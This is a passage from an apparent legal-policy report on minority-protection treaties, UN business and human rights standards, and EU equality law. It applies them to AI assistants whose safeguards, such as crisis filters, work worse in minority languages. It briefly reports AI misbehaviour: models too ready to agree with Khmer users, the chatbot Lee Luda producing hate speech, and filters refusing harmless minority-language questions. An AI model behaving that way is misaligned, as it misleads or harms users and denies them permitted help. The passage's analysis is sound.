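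## Who counts as a minority and what minority-protection treaties add

Minority-protection treaties require more of states than equality cases usually do, because some of them require governments to help minorities as well as treat them the same as everyone else. But each treaty protects only certain groups, which are not always the ones that AI safeguards serve worst.

### Four overlapping categories

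The term "low-resource language" refers only to a shortage of data and has no legal consequences. A language with tens of millions of speakers can be low-resource.

A linguistic minority is a group of people in a state who share a language that is not the majority's. Article 27 of the ICCPR protects its members. Under the UN Human Rights Committee's *CCPR General Comment No. 23* (1994), whether a minority exists depends on objective criteria, so a government can't avoid the article by announcing that it has no minorities. Members need not be citizens or permanent residents, so migrant workers and even visitors can qualify. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on minority issues* (2023), Fernand de Varennes, the UN's independent expert on minority issues until 2023, includes migrants and speakers of official languages if they make up less than half of a state's population, as well as users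 of sign languages.

The Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 1995, does not define "national minority". Individuals may choose whether to be treated as members of a minority, but governments largely decide which groups are eligible. The European Union has no common definition either. After visiting the EU institutions, de Varennes's successor, Levrat, observes in *End-of-Mission Statement* (2026) that each member state therefore makes its own choice, with very inconsistent results. The Advisory Committee, the expert body that monitors the Framework Convention, prefers to consider who is covered article by article, so that people can benefit from the rights most relevant to their situation. In the Council of Europe's *14th activity report* (2024), the committee welcomed a more flexible approach in several states.

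The term "regional or minority language" comes from another Council of Europe treaty, the European Charter for Regional or Minority Languages of 1992. The Charter covers languages that a state's own nationals have traditionally used in its territory, that only a minority of the population speaks, and that differ from the official language. This definition excludes dialects of the official language and the languages of migrants (Tóth, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Minorities' Language Rights*).

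Six examples show how little the four categories coincide:

| Language and place | Low-resource? | Linguistic minority (ICCPR)? | National minority (Framework Convention)? | Charter language? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu in India | Yes | Yes | No, India has not joined | No, India has not joined |
| Catalan in Spain | In between | Yes | Possibly, Spain has joined | Yes |
| Romani in Europe | Yes | Yes | Often, but states decide | Yes, in many states that have joined |
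| Cantonese in Canada | In between | Yes | No, Canada has not joined | No, Canada has not joined |
| Russian in Latvia | No | Yes | Possibly, Latvia has joined | No, Latvia has not joined |
| Khmer in Cambodia | Yes | No | No, Cambodia has not joined | No, Cambodia has not joined |

Khmer is the clearest example of a low-resource language whose speakers are not always a minority in law. Shah and colleagues found models too ready to agree with users in Khmer and other low-resource languages. Most Cambodians speak Khmer, so no treaty on minorities helps them in their own country. Khmer speakers in Vietnam use the same software with the same weaknesses, but they do count as a linguistic minority.

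Russian in the Baltic states is the reverse case. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have joined the Framework Convention but not the Charter. Far more text exists in Russian than in Latvian, so an AI assistant may well protect Latvia's Russian-speaking minority better than its Latvian-speaking majority. Even so, an assistant could recognise despair in a message from a Russian speaker in Riga and then offer a helpline that operates only in Russia. De Varennes lists Latvia's Russian speakers among the minorities whom states have denied citizenship, but Article 27 protects them whether or not they are citizens.

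Article 27 also protects Cantonese speakers in Canada, because it covers migrants. The Charter would not help them even if Canada joined, because it excludes migrants' languages. De Varennes treats Cantonese as a full language and counts its speakers as a minority in China too. The Canadian team in the government institutes' joint test found no significant gap between English and Cantonese, so being a minority does not prove that a group has worse safeguards.

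Catalan is a minority language in Spain and the official language of neighbouring Andorra. Its speakers are fairly well served online. According to the Council of Europe's *Study on certain aspects of regional or minority language protection* (2026), YouTube offers its menus in Catalan, Basque and Galician, and the only other minority languages it offers are also languages of another state.

Romani can belong to all four categories at once. The Roma are the EU's largest ethnic minority, as Levrat notes, but none of the main tests of AI safeguards included their language. Ethnicity and language don't always match, though. A Roma woman in Budapest whose first language is Hungarian belongs to a protected minority but gets the same Hungarian safeguards as her neighbours.

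### Counting minorities by state

Telugu speakers are the majority in the Indian states of Andhra Pradesh and Telangana, so whether they are a minority depends on whether one counts within those states or across India. The rule comes from *Ballantyne v. Canada*, a case about three English speakers with businesses in Quebec (UN Human Rights Committee, *Views of the Human Rights Committee under article 5, paragraph 4*, 1993). John Ballantyne and Elizabeth Davidson sold paintings and clothes, mostly to other English speakers. Gordon McIntyre ran a funeral home in a town where about 5,600 of the 15,600 inhabitants spoke English.

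Quebec banned languages other than French on outdoor commercial signs. Officials told McIntyre that his sign, "Kelly Funeral Home", broke the rules, and he removed it. In December 1988, a week after Canada's Supreme Court ruled against the ban, Quebec passed a new law that kept it in force outdoors.

The Committee held that a group must be a minority in the state as a whole, not just in a province, for Article 27 to protect it. English speakers were outnumbered in Quebec but not in Canada, so the three English-speaking claimants had no claim under the article. The Committee added that a group can be the majority in its province and still be a minority in its state. French speakers in Canada therefore qualify, and so do Telugu speakers in India. A company that sells an assistant in Andhra Pradesh can't argue that Telugu speakers lack minority protection because they are the majority there.

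The three also alleged discrimination, but the Committee rejected that claim because the ban also applied to French speakers, who could not advertise in English either. A company that runs one filter for everyone could cite this reasoning, but *Ballantyne* is weak support if the filter misses far more messages in one language than in another. The Committee hardly considered whom the ban hurt, although the definition of discrimination it had adopted four years earlier includes harmful effects.

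The business owners did win on freedom of expression. The Committee accepted that French was vulnerable in Canada but thought Quebec could protect it without banning English, for example by requiring signs in both languages. Similarly, a government worried about English-speaking AI would probably find it easier to defend a law requiring decent safeguards in the local language than one banning every assistant without them.

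### The Framework Convention, article by article

The Council of Europe's 2026 study lists 38 states that have joined the Framework Convention. Neither the United States nor France, where Mistral is based, is among them. The treaty can still matter to users of American and French products, because member states have duties towards the minorities on their territory wherever the software comes from.

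#### Article 4: full and effective equality

The first paragraph of Article 4 prohibits discrimination based on belonging to a national minority, which adds little to the ICCPR. Under the second, states undertake to adopt, "where necessary, adequate measures" to promote full and effective equality between the minority and the majority in all areas of economic, social, political and cultural life. In doing so, they must take account of the minority's specific conditions. Under the third, such measures do not count as discrimination.

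Article 4 thus settles the conflict between equal and differential treatment that Elizabeth Monroe noticed during the drafting of the Universal Declaration. Suppose a country has a million majority-language speakers and 50,000 minority-language speakers. Its government pays $200,000 for training examples and test messages in the minority language, or $4 for each minority speaker and nothing for anyone else. Majority-language taxpayers who complained of unequal treatment would have no case under Article 4, provided the spending was an adequate way of correcting a real disadvantage.

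Tóth argues that Article 4 can already serve as a basis for giving minorities access to AI tools, especially instant translation. Minorities often have less money than the majority, and the best tools may be expensive at first. Tóth reads the article as requiring "all necessary measures", but the treaty's wording is weaker and requires a state to take only adequate measures, and only where necessary.

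Providing an assistant with weak safeguards could also do harm. If a government gave every minority-language speaker a free assistant that missed a quarter of suicidal messages, more people would rely on the weaker safeguard. A government that invoked Article 4 to provide an assistant would have good reason to test the assistant's safeguards first.

#### Article 6: protection from threats and hostility

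Under Article 6, states must take appropriate measures to protect people from threats, discrimination, hostility or violence that result from their ethnic, cultural, linguistic or religious identity. The Advisory Committee considers this article the broadest in scope because it applies to everyone living in the state. Cantonese speakers in Britain can benefit from it even if Britain does not recognise them as a national minority. The committee has also praised national strategies against online hatred.

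Threats and hostility often come from private people, so Article 6 requires states to address more than the conduct of their own officials. This makes it a natural basis for rules on filters that miss hate speech. But those filters do not always need to work in the minority's language. People who hate Roma in Hungary mostly write in Hungarian, so protecting Roma from them requires a good Hungarian filter. A Romani filter matters when the abuse is in Romani, for instance when a man threatens a former partner or a stranger uses a model to translate insults into Romani.

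A missed suicidal message fits Article 6 less easily because the danger does not come from someone else's hostility. The article would cover it only if the weaker crisis response was itself an act of discrimination, so the argument would again depend on the ordinary discrimination test.

#### Article 9: the media

Article 9 protects the freedom to receive and impart information in a minority language without interference by public authorities. A private company that refuses harmless questions is not a public authority. But states must also ensure, within their legal systems, that members of national minorities do not face discrimination in access to the media, and this duty can extend to privately owned media.

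It is unclear whether a chatbot counts as media under Article 9, which mentions print, radio, television and cinema. The Advisory Committee accepts that the media have changed so much that states need new approaches to the article, and the 2026 study defines "new media" as interactive content on platforms such as websites, social media and digital games. There is a fairly good case for including an assistant that summarises the day's news in Basque. If its filter blocked harmless political questions asked in Basque but allowed them in Spanish, Article 9 would be relevant. The case is much weaker for an assistant that helps someone write a letter.

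#### Article 10: using the language

Article 10 of the Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities recognises the right to use a minority language freely and without interference, in private and in public, in speech and in writing. Typing to an AI assistant in Sámi is one such use, but freedom from interference does not guarantee that the assistant's reply will be safe.

The article becomes more demanding when public authorities use AI themselves. States must "endeavour to ensure, as far as possible" that people can use their language with administrative authorities. This applies only where the minority has traditionally lived or lives in substantial numbers, and only if its members request it and have a real need. If a town hall in such an area replaced a bilingual clerk with a chatbot that often misunderstands the minority language, the town could hardly claim to have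 done everything possible, because the clerk had provided a better service in that language.

The wording on arrests is much firmer. States guarantee that members of national minorities will be told promptly, in a language they understand, why they were arrested. A police force that relied on an AI interpreter would still be responsible if the interpreter got the charges wrong.

#### Enforcement

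All these duties fall on states, and the wording leaves them wide discretion. Each state reports to the Council of Europe within a year of joining and periodically after that. The Advisory Committee then gives an opinion, and the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, adopts a resolution. Individuals can't bring complaints under the treaty, and Tóth points out that it has no effective judicial oversight.

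The process is also slow. By May 2024, some 26 years after the treaty took effect, the Advisory Committee had completed its fifth round of monitoring for most states, so a round takes about five years. AI companies release new models every few months, so by the time an opinion appeared, the model that prompted it would probably be several versions out of date.

The Charter gives governments even more choice. According to Tóth, a state must accept a set of general obligations but only 35 of 98 possible measures. EU law does not make up for these weaknesses. Levrat notes that the treaty article under which the EU legislates against discrimination covers ethnic origin but not language, although the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights lists language. A Roma customer treated worse for being Roma can invoke national law based on an EU directive, but a Breton speaker treated worse because of language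 has no equivalent claim unless a court accepts language as a sign of ethnic origin.

Levrat also criticises the many EU countries that do not collect data on ethnicity or religion, which makes discrimination hard to prove. Safeguards are easier to check, because an evaluator can measure how often an assistant misses suicidal messages in Breton without knowing its users' ethnicity.

### Article 27 and the UN Declaration on minorities

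Only two of the nine UN human rights treaties expressly mention minorities, according to the Tom Lantos Institute's *Handbook on the minority rights jurisprudence*, and one of them is the ICCPR. Under Article 27, states with ethnic, religious or linguistic minorities may not deny members of those minorities the right to use their own language "in community with the other members of their group".

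Although Article 27 is phrased as a prohibition, the UN Human Rights Committee derives positive duties from it in General Comment No. 23. States must protect the right against their own officials and against "the acts of other persons within the State party". Those persons plausibly include companies that operate in the country. People can also complain to the Committee about violations if their state has accepted its complaints procedure, while the Framework Convention has no similar procedure.

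It is harder to show that a poor safeguard denies anyone the use of their language. A messaging service whose filter misclassifies harmless Tibetan messages as threats and deletes them comes close, since it stops members of the group from talking to one another. A chatbot that misses a suicidal message in Tibetan fails its user badly, but it doesn't prevent Tibetan speakers from using the language together. The right to life combined with the prohibition of discrimination is a better legal basis for addressing that failure.

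Article 27 adds more on whether to tell bilingual users to switch to the safer language, a remedy that looked attractive under discrimination law. Switching protects them, but it also means they use the minority language less. According to the Committee, Article 27 aims to ensure the survival and continued development of minorities' identity. If people come to use assistants for much of their daily reading and writing, a standing warning that their own language is less safe will push them away from it. The company should still give the warning because a life matters more than the choice of language, but a state that took Article 27 seriously would treat switching as a temporary measure.

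The Committee also expects states to take positive measures where a minority needs them to maintain its language. Such measures may favour the minority, provided they correct conditions that impair its rights under Article 27 and rest on reasonable and objective criteria. They must also treat minorities fairly relative to one another. Tóth worries that companies and states will develop AI for larger minorities and neglect smaller ones. A government that paid for safeguards in one minority language would need a good reason for leaving out another, such as a much smaller safeguard gap in the language left out.

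In 1992 the UN General Assembly adopted a separate Declaration on minorities, which affirms their right to use their language in private and in public, "without interference or any form of discrimination". It is a resolution, not a treaty, and Tóth considers it debatable whether its provisions have become customary law. Its wording is more cautious where rights cost money, as with teaching in the mother tongue, on which states "should" act "wherever possible". A Catalan speaker could cite the Declaration to support a reading of Article 27, but would struggle to rely on the Declaration alone.

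### What monitoring bodies have said about AI

The experts who monitor the European Charter addressed AI in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT. The Council of Europe's *Statement on the promotion of regional or minority languages through artificial intelligence* (2022) welcomes AI applications that use these languages. The experts expected these applications to make the languages easier to use in daily life, raise their prestige and encourage more people to learn them. They urged states to include minority languages in AI research and to work with speakers and private companies. They did not discuss safety, which is understandable because the main complaint at the time was that software did not work in these languages at all.

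De Varennes was far more alarmed in August 2023, writing in a report to the General Assembly that AI could "supercharge" the hatred minorities face. The report's example is Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot withdrawn in January 2021, a few weeks after launch, because it produced hate speech against minorities. De Varennes called for global regulation, legal liability for the owners of the technology, and an international AI safety organisation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and proposed a global treaty on minority rights that would address the dangers of AI.

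Neither document considers an assistant that is useful in a minority language but protects speakers of that language less well than it protects other users. Someone who shared the Charter experts' enthusiasm might want companies to add languages quickly and improve the safeguards later, while someone who shared de Varennes's fears might keep an assistant out of a language until its safeguards were good. The second approach could leave speakers of small languages waiting for years. De Varennes's proposals concern hatred and disinformation, so they give little guidance on how long to wait.

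The Council of Europe's 2026 study comes somewhat closer to the problem, warning that languages with little or no digital infrastructure, such as automatic translation and speech recognition, risk further marginalisation as AI spreads. It recommends that states support AI tools in minority languages and suggests that they work with technology companies. The study is mainly concerned with whether tools exist rather than whether they are safe, but the same text collections and native speakers could help both to build the tools and to make them safe.

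Minority organisations have also begun to discuss AI. A 2026 notice by FUEN, a federation of European minorities, *Statement by UN Special Rapporteur highlights gaps in EU minority protection*, appears beside announcements of events on AI and minority languages, dialects and education. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights published a report in June 2026 on states' obligations throughout the life cycle of AI systems. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* describes the report's central idea as human rights due diligence, a continuing process of finding and preventing harm to rights. A company that never tests its product in Romani is unlikely to find the harm the product does in that language.

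### When the company has a good excuse

Minority treaties matter most when an ordinary discrimination claim fails. If the hypothetical company has done its best with the available data, it can probably justify a recognition rate of 75% for now, and the discrimination claim would fail.

If the country has joined the Framework Convention and recognises the group as a national minority, its government must consider what adequate measures would bring minority-language speakers closer to full and effective equality. It could pay for a collection of text, or hire native speakers and clinicians to write training examples and test messages. Public funding would answer much of the company's objection about cost, because paying for the work would no longer depend on how much revenue a small language brings in. Article 15 of the Convention, on effective participation in public affairs, also gives the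 minority's members a claim to be heard on how the government spends the money.

The government might reasonably spend the money on bilingual helpline staff rather than on the assistant. If nobody at the national helpline speaks the minority language, raising the recognition rate from 75% to 85% would refer ten more people in every hundred to staff who could not talk to them. Hiring bilingual staff would help the 75 in every hundred whom the assistant already recognises. The state could then have a good case that it had met its duty under Article 4, even though the company's safeguards were still far from equal.

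None of these treaties binds the company or sets a recognition rate, and they cover only some of the people whose languages have weak safeguards. Khmer speakers are the majority in Cambodia, so a claim on their behalf there has to rest on Article 2 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the equality clauses of the Covenants, which protect speakers of every language.

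## What human rights standards ask of private companies

Like the minority treaties, the two Covenants bind only the states that have joined them, and companies can't join. In General Comment No. 31 (2004), the UN Human Rights Committee said that the obligations in the ICCPR have no direct effect between private parties, and that the Covenant is no substitute for a country's own civil and criminal law. Minority-language users whom the hypothetical assistant has failed can complain to the Committee only about a state, not about the company.

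### The preamble argument

The preamble of the Universal Declaration calls on "every individual and every organ of society", not only states, to strive to promote respect for the Declaration's rights. Louis Henkin, an American scholar of human rights law, wrote in 1999 that this phrase "excludes no one, no company, no market, no cyberspace". Articles 29 and 30 support his reading. Under Article 29, everyone has duties to the community, and Article 30 rules out reading the Declaration as giving any "State, group or person" a right to destroy the rights of others.

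The preamble's phrase "every individual and every organ of society" is too broad to create legal duties, because it covers individuals on the same terms as companies. If it barred a developer from distinguishing between languages, it would also bar someone from doing so when choosing a babysitter, and few lawyers would accept that. The preamble also mentions "progressive measures, national and international" alongside teaching and education, and such measures are mostly adopted by governments.

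The phrase has had more influence as a basis for expectations of companies. John Ruggie, a Harvard political scientist, echoed it in the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which describe companies as "specialized organs of society" that must obey the law and respect human rights. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the principles that June, but by their own terms they create no new obligations in international law.

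Letnar Cernic (2025) argues that the Guiding Principles have since become the "central binding instrument" in the field. This claim is difficult to reconcile with their text, though practice offers some support. *AI misuse and corporate influence present 'clear and present' challenge* (Global Issues, 2025) reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, pointed to recent rulings in Brazil, Britain, the United States, Thailand and Colombia that companies can be accountable for human rights abuses linked to their business. But legal liability still depends largely on national law. Governments are also still negotiating a binding agreement on business and human rights, and would have much less to negotiate if the Guiding Principles already bound companies. A user can therefore cite the preamble when criticising a developer, but probably cannot sue on that basis.

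### The state's duty to protect

General Comment No. 31 says that a state can violate the ICCPR by permitting private harm or failing to take appropriate measures to prevent, investigate, punish or redress it. States must also protect people from private discrimination in fields that affect basic aspects of ordinary life, such as work or housing. This duty arguably extends to AI assistants that people consult about their health, jobs and debts. The Committee's General Comment No. 36 (2018), on the right to life, says that states should take adequate measures to prevent suicides.

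The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *ICESCR General Comment No 24* (2017) is more demanding than the Guiding Principles, which recommend that governments use a "smart mix" of mandatory and voluntary measures. The comment requires states to prohibit discrimination by private entities in the exercise of economic and social rights, and to adopt laws that make companies carry out human rights due diligence.

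The duty to protect concerns a state's conduct, so a state is not automatically responsible when a private assistant misses a suicidal message. In the hypothetical case, the state has probably done its duty if it requires companies to test their crisis response in every language they advertise and a regulator checks the results, even if the assistant still recognises only 75 of 100 messages in the minority language. The state has probably failed in its duty if the regulator has received complaints for years and never investigated them.

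The duty falls most clearly on the state where the user lives, but the developer's home state is often better placed to act. The Guiding Principles state that international law does not generally require home states to regulate what their companies do abroad. But General Comment No. 24 holds that states that have joined the economic and social Covenant must take steps to prevent and redress abuses abroad by companies they can control. France has joined, so on this view it should take reasonable steps if Mistral's models endanger the health of Wolof speakers in Senegal. The United States has not joined, so the comment does not require it to act on abuses abroad by American developers.

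The UN human rights office's June 2026 study of what these duties mean for AI (A/HRC/62/33) has a title that begins "States' obligations under international human rights law" (UN Human Rights Council, 2026). García Salamanca explains in *State Obligations in the Digital Age* that the study treats due diligence as an old obligation of states and not just as a tool for companies. One of its sources is the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, in which a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a private smelter that damaged land in the United States.

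Under the study's approach, a state must act on risks it knows or ought to know about, including those already documented in scientific literature. Governments whose own institutes found weaker safeguards in several languages in their joint test would therefore struggle to claim they did not know about the problem.

According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, the study also recommends that states look for harm to groups as well as individuals. A safeguard gap is a good example, because no single conversation reveals it. The CADE Project's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* lists independent audits and monitoring in real use among the study's recommendations. García Salamanca criticises the study for not exploring how anyone would enforce these obligations against a state that lacked the will or technical capacity to meet them. Capacity could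 be a problem with small languages, since a regulator may struggle to find even one clinician who speaks the language and can judge the replies.

### When a public body deploys the assistant

If the state's health ministry licenses the hypothetical assistant and offers it on a public mental health website, the ministry itself is giving one group of users weaker protection than another. Articles 2 and 26 of the ICCPR then apply to it directly, and it has to justify the difference. It can't simply blame its supplier, because under the Guiding Principles states keep their human rights obligations when they hand a service to a private company.

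People also usually cannot walk away from a public service as they can from a business, according to the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025). The report gives the example of COVID-19 cash transfers in Nigeria, where automated criteria such as owning a mobile phone and having a bank account may have excluded people. A chatbot that misread benefit claims in a minority language could exclude people in a similar way, even if the eligibility rules never mentioned language.

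A ministry has the most influence before it signs the contract. Chile uses its standard tender documents to ask AI suppliers for statistical measures of fairness and an analysis of bias. A ministry could also ask for the rates of missed suicidal messages and false alarms in each language. Without such a request, it might accept a supplier's overall recognition rate of 94%, which can hide a lower rate in a minority language. The hypothetical assistant would score 94% overall if one suicidal message in twenty was in the minority language.

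The Working Group warns that public buyers often lack the time and expertise to question suppliers' claims. The UN human rights office adds in its study that many countries have no binding human rights standards for buying AI, and that states should refrain from some deployments if they cannot reduce the risks. Not offering the assistant in the minority language would avoid unequal safeguards but deny its speakers a service that others receive, unless the ministry provided an alternative. The ministry could instead send every minority-language message to bilingual staff until the assistant improved. If there were few such messages, this might cost less than fixing the filter.

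### The responsibility to respect

The Guiding Principles ask every company, wherever it operates, to avoid infringing human rights and to address any harm to them that it is involved in. This responsibility exists even where a government does nothing. It covers at least the rights in the Universal Declaration and the two Covenants, so a company that follows the Guiding Principles has to measure its conduct against Article 2 even though the article does not bind it. The Guiding Principles also point companies to UN standards on linguistic minorities when their business may harm members of those minorities.

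A company's charitable work does not offset its failure to respect human rights. For example, a developer that funds a Basque dictionary still has to address a crisis filter that works badly in Basque.

The Guiding Principles themselves impose no penalty on a company that ignores this responsibility. In an open letter in September 2026, Türk called voluntary self-regulation by the developers of the most advanced AI "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (2026).

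What a company should do about a harm depends on how it is involved:

| Involvement | Example | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | Its filter blocks a harmless medical question in the minority language | Stop the harm and provide a remedy |
| It contributes to the harm | Its weak minority-language safeguards help a fraudster write scam messages | End its own contribution, use its influence to reduce the remaining harm, and help provide a remedy |
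| Its product is linked to the harm through another business | A telephone company builds the model into its own service and switches off the crisis filter | Use its influence over the telephone company, or consider ending the relationship |

A missed suicidal message is harder to classify. The company could deny causing any harm because the assistant did not create the user's despair, but the Guiding Principles count omissions as part of a company's activities, and this company invited people to use the assistant in their own language. If someone confided in the assistant instead of calling a friend, the company plausibly contributed to the harm. If the user would have told nobody, the assistant may not have made things worse. In the earlier example, 10 of the 25 minority-language users whose messages the assistant missed would otherwise have sought help.

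### Due diligence on the hypothetical assistant

Human rights due diligence under the Guiding Principles has four parts: assessing effects on rights, acting on the findings, tracking the results and communicating them.

The assessment should start before launch. The company would have to measure how often the assistant misses suicidal messages and raises false alarms in each language, using messages that native speakers wrote rather than translations from English. It should also consult the people at risk, directly if possible, and allow for language barriers. Speakers might describe problems that no recognition test would reveal, such as a national helpline where nobody understands their language.

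Suppose tests show that the filter's recognition rate is 95% in the majority language and 75% in the minority language. Under the Guiding Principles, the company should make someone responsible for the problem and give them a budget. That person could lower the filter's threshold in the minority language or use machine translation as a second check. If neither worked, the company could temporarily stop advertising the assistant in that language. Marketing staff might object, which is why the Guiding Principles call for human rights findings to influence decisions across the whole company.

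Tracking means repeating the tests when the product changes, since an update that improves the majority language can leave the minority language unchanged or make it worse. The Guiding Principles recommend particular efforts to track effects on groups at risk of marginalisation, and suggest breaking data down by gender where relevant. The obvious equivalent here is to break it down by language. The company should also collect complaints through a form that people can fill in without using the majority language.

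Finally, the company should publish enough information for outsiders to judge whether its response is adequate, in a form that the intended audience can use. A system card falls short if it gives only one average for all languages, or if it appears only in English when most of the people at risk don't read English.

Companies have good reason not to publish all their safeguard test results. If a company announced that its safeguards against bomb-making requests were weakest in Javanese, attackers would know which language to use. The Guiding Principles allow companies to withhold such results, because disclosures should not endanger the people affected. The company could give those results to an independent auditor and still publish its crisis-response rates, which would be of little use to an attacker.

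None of these steps sets a minimum score. A company that followed all of them but still recognised only 75 of 100 messages would meet the standard as long as it kept working on the problem, while one that reached 85 by luck and never tested would not have carried out due diligence.

### Ranking harms by severity

Under the Guiding Principles, companies that cannot fix everything at once should start with the most severe harms. Severity depends on how grave a harm is (scale), how many people it affects (scope) and whether it can be undone (irremediable character). Small languages tend to rank lower when the harms are otherwise the same, because fewer people are affected, but they can rank higher when their speakers face graver or less reversible harms.

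Suppose an AI assistant misses suicidal messages in a language with 20,000 speakers and wrongly refuses harmless homework questions from a million majority-language users. The missed messages are the more severe problem, even though they affect fewer people, because they can lead to death, which is irreversible and as grave as harm can be. A 2012 United Nations guide explains that a harm can be severe because of its gravity, the number of people affected or its irreversibility, and that one of these is enough. A harm with few victims can therefore still be severe.

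But if the assistant misses suicidal messages in both languages, the harms are equally grave and irreversible, and differ only in how many people they affect. Suppose 1,000 suicidal people a year write to the assistant in the majority language, and it misses 50 of them. Another 20 write in each of ten small languages, and it misses 5 in each. A company that ranked the languages individually would put the majority language first. If it grouped the small languages together, they would also account for 50 missed people and would tie for first.

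The Guiding Principles don't settle how to group harms, so a company could make small languages look unimportant by listing them separately. But they tell companies to pay special attention to people at heightened risk of marginalisation, which is a reason to group the languages when the same weakness affects them all. Improving them together may also be a better use of money. Raising recognition from 75% to 90% in all ten languages would reach 30 more people a year, while raising it from 95% to 96% in the majority language would reach 10. A shared multilingual filter might make it affordable to improve all ten, though cost doesn't affect how severe a harm is.

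The Guiding Principles expect companies to address all the harm they are involved in, so ranking only determines the order of work. A low ranking can justify a delay but not permanent neglect. Small developers get some allowance for limited resources, but if the possible harm is severe, their measures need to match it.

### Companies that buy AI

Many people use an AI model through a bank, insurer or telephone company that did not build it. The Working Group's 2025 report, A/HRC/59/53, covers these buyers and governments that purchase AI. It largely leaves out developers, although the Working Group notes that the same responsibilities apply at every stage of an AI system's life. A 2025 report by the UN human rights office does cover developers. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, it recommends that states require due diligence across the whole life cycle.

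The Working Group says little about language. It observes that most AI systems are trained in English and are therefore less accurate in other languages, and it mentions some states' efforts to train systems in their own languages. This is true of accuracy in general, but safeguards are not always weaker in other languages. Grok and DeepSeek models, for example, gave more unsafe answers in English than in low-resource languages. The Working Group's examples of people at heightened risk include women, children, Indigenous Peoples and people with disabilities but not linguistic minorities, although the list is open-ended.

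The Working Group still offers useful advice to buyers, who should know which AI systems they use, assess the effects on rights, and require suppliers to help address any harm. An insurer that builds the hypothetical assistant into a health app can't retrain the model, but it can ask for test results in each language and decide where to offer the app. If the developer refuses, the insurer may have too little influence on its own, so the Working Group encourages buyers to share information and act together. If a thorough test of the minority-language version costs $100,000, ten buyers could pay $10,000 each.

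Long supply chains make it easy for each company to blame another. The Working Group cites Spain's football league, which was fined over the alleged lack of a data protection assessment for biometric systems in stadiums and replied that it was not responsible for processing the data. Similarly, an insurer whose health app missed a suicidal message might blame the model's developer, which might in turn blame the insurer for using a general-purpose model in a health app. To help victims in such disputes, the Working Group recommends that states shift the burden of proof for AI-related harm to businesses and public authorities.

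### Facebook in Myanmar and Ethiopia

Facebook's record in Myanmar is the best-known case in which weak language coverage led to a human rights failing. Reuters reported in 2018 that only two of the people reviewing posts for Facebook in early 2015 spoke Burmese. Facebook commissioned an assessment from BSR, a corporate responsibility consultancy, which concluded that before 2018 the company had not done enough to stop people from using the platform to stir up division and incite violence, as Sabadin and colleagues recount. The failure was especially serious because Facebook was effectively the internet for many people in Myanmar. A UN fact-finding mission also called the company's response "slow and ineffective" in 2018.

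Facebook agreed that it should have done more and had hired about 100 Burmese-speaking reviewers by the end of 2018. That was a remedy for future users, but the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority who had fled mass killings by Myanmar's army, received much less. Refugees in Bangladesh asked the company to pay for a $1 million education project, and it refused, saying it did not directly engage in philanthropy. Amnesty International concluded in 2022 that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had contributed to the abuses and owed the Rohingya reparations. If Amnesty is right, the refugees were asking for the remedy that the Guiding Principles expect of a company that contributes to harm, rather than charity.

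Similar failures followed in Ethiopia. Amnesty reported in 2023 that during the war in the north, Meta's moderation systems had failed to detect and respond properly to posts attacking the Tigrayan community, while its algorithms spread them further. In December 2021, the Oversight Board had recommended an independent assessment that would include whether Meta's language capabilities in Ethiopia were adequate to protect users' rights. A company could meet that standard without matching the quality of its English service.

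In 2022, the son of a murdered Tigrayan professor sued Meta in Kenya along with other claimants, asking for more content moderators and a fund for victims. Kenya's High Court ruled in April 2025 that it could hear the case, but did not decide whether Meta was liable.

These cases are imperfect precedents for a claim of language discrimination. Sabadin and colleagues write that the communities most at risk were those whose languages the systems served least. But in Myanmar, much of the hatred was in Burmese, the majority language, while the Rohingya have their own language. They suffered because Facebook could not read what others were writing about them. The case strongly supports expecting a company to understand the main languages of a country where it operates, but it offers less guidance on what the company owes people who write to it in a minority language.

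Facebook also spread other people's posts to large audiences, whereas an assistant usually answers one person at a time. A single reply can therefore do less damage, but the developer has fewer excuses for it because its own product generated it.

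## Laws and voluntary commitments that reach AI developers

Nobody can sue a company for ignoring the UN Guiding Principles, so users whom an AI assistant has failed need a national or regional law. Few such laws can help with a safeguard gap, because to do so a law must cover language (by name or through a related ground), bind private firms, and apply to unintended differences in performance.

### Equality law in the European Union

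Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on grounds including language and membership of a national minority. The Charter has had the force of a treaty since 2009, but it generally does not bind companies. It binds the EU's institutions, and member states when they apply EU law.

In *Egenberger* (2018), a dispute between a job applicant and a Protestant church organisation, the EU's Court of Justice held that people can rely on the ban on religious discrimination in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights against a private party, but only in a field that EU law covers. The case met that condition because an EU directive dealt with religion in employment. No directive deals with language in consumer services, so a Breton speaker challenging weaker safeguards would have to persuade the court that the EU's rules on AI or consumer protection bring the case within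 EU law.

The Race Equality Directive of 2000 binds private businesses that offer goods and services to the public, covers indirect discrimination, and shifts the burden of proof once a claimant has shown facts that suggest discrimination. But it covers only racial or ethnic origin, so a claim about language has to be framed as one of ethnic discrimination.

*CHEZ* (2015) shows how that might work. An electricity company in the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa had put the meters in a mostly Roma district six to seven metres above the ground, instead of the usual 1.7 metres or so, saying it wanted to prevent tampering. A shopkeeper who was not Roma complained that she couldn't read her meter. The Court of Justice held that she could rely on the directive because she suffered alongside her Roma neighbours, and it listed a common language among the things that mark an ethnic group. The case was about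 the worse service that came with the electricity, which was the same for everyone in Dupnitsa. Romani speakers who get a weaker crisis response from an AI system could make a similar complaint.

A later case, *Jyske Finans* (2017), limits the argument. A Danish lender asked a customer born in Bosnia for extra identification because his birthplace was outside the EU and its close partners. The court found no discrimination, partly because the practice did not disadvantage any particular ethnic group. A filter that fails only in Romani clearly disadvantages the Roma, but if a filter fails in forty unrelated languages, the company could cite *Jyske Finans* and argue that it disadvantages no particular group. However, it would be odd if a wider failure were easier to defend, and each group could respond by bringing its own claim.

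### Europe's rules for AI and online platforms

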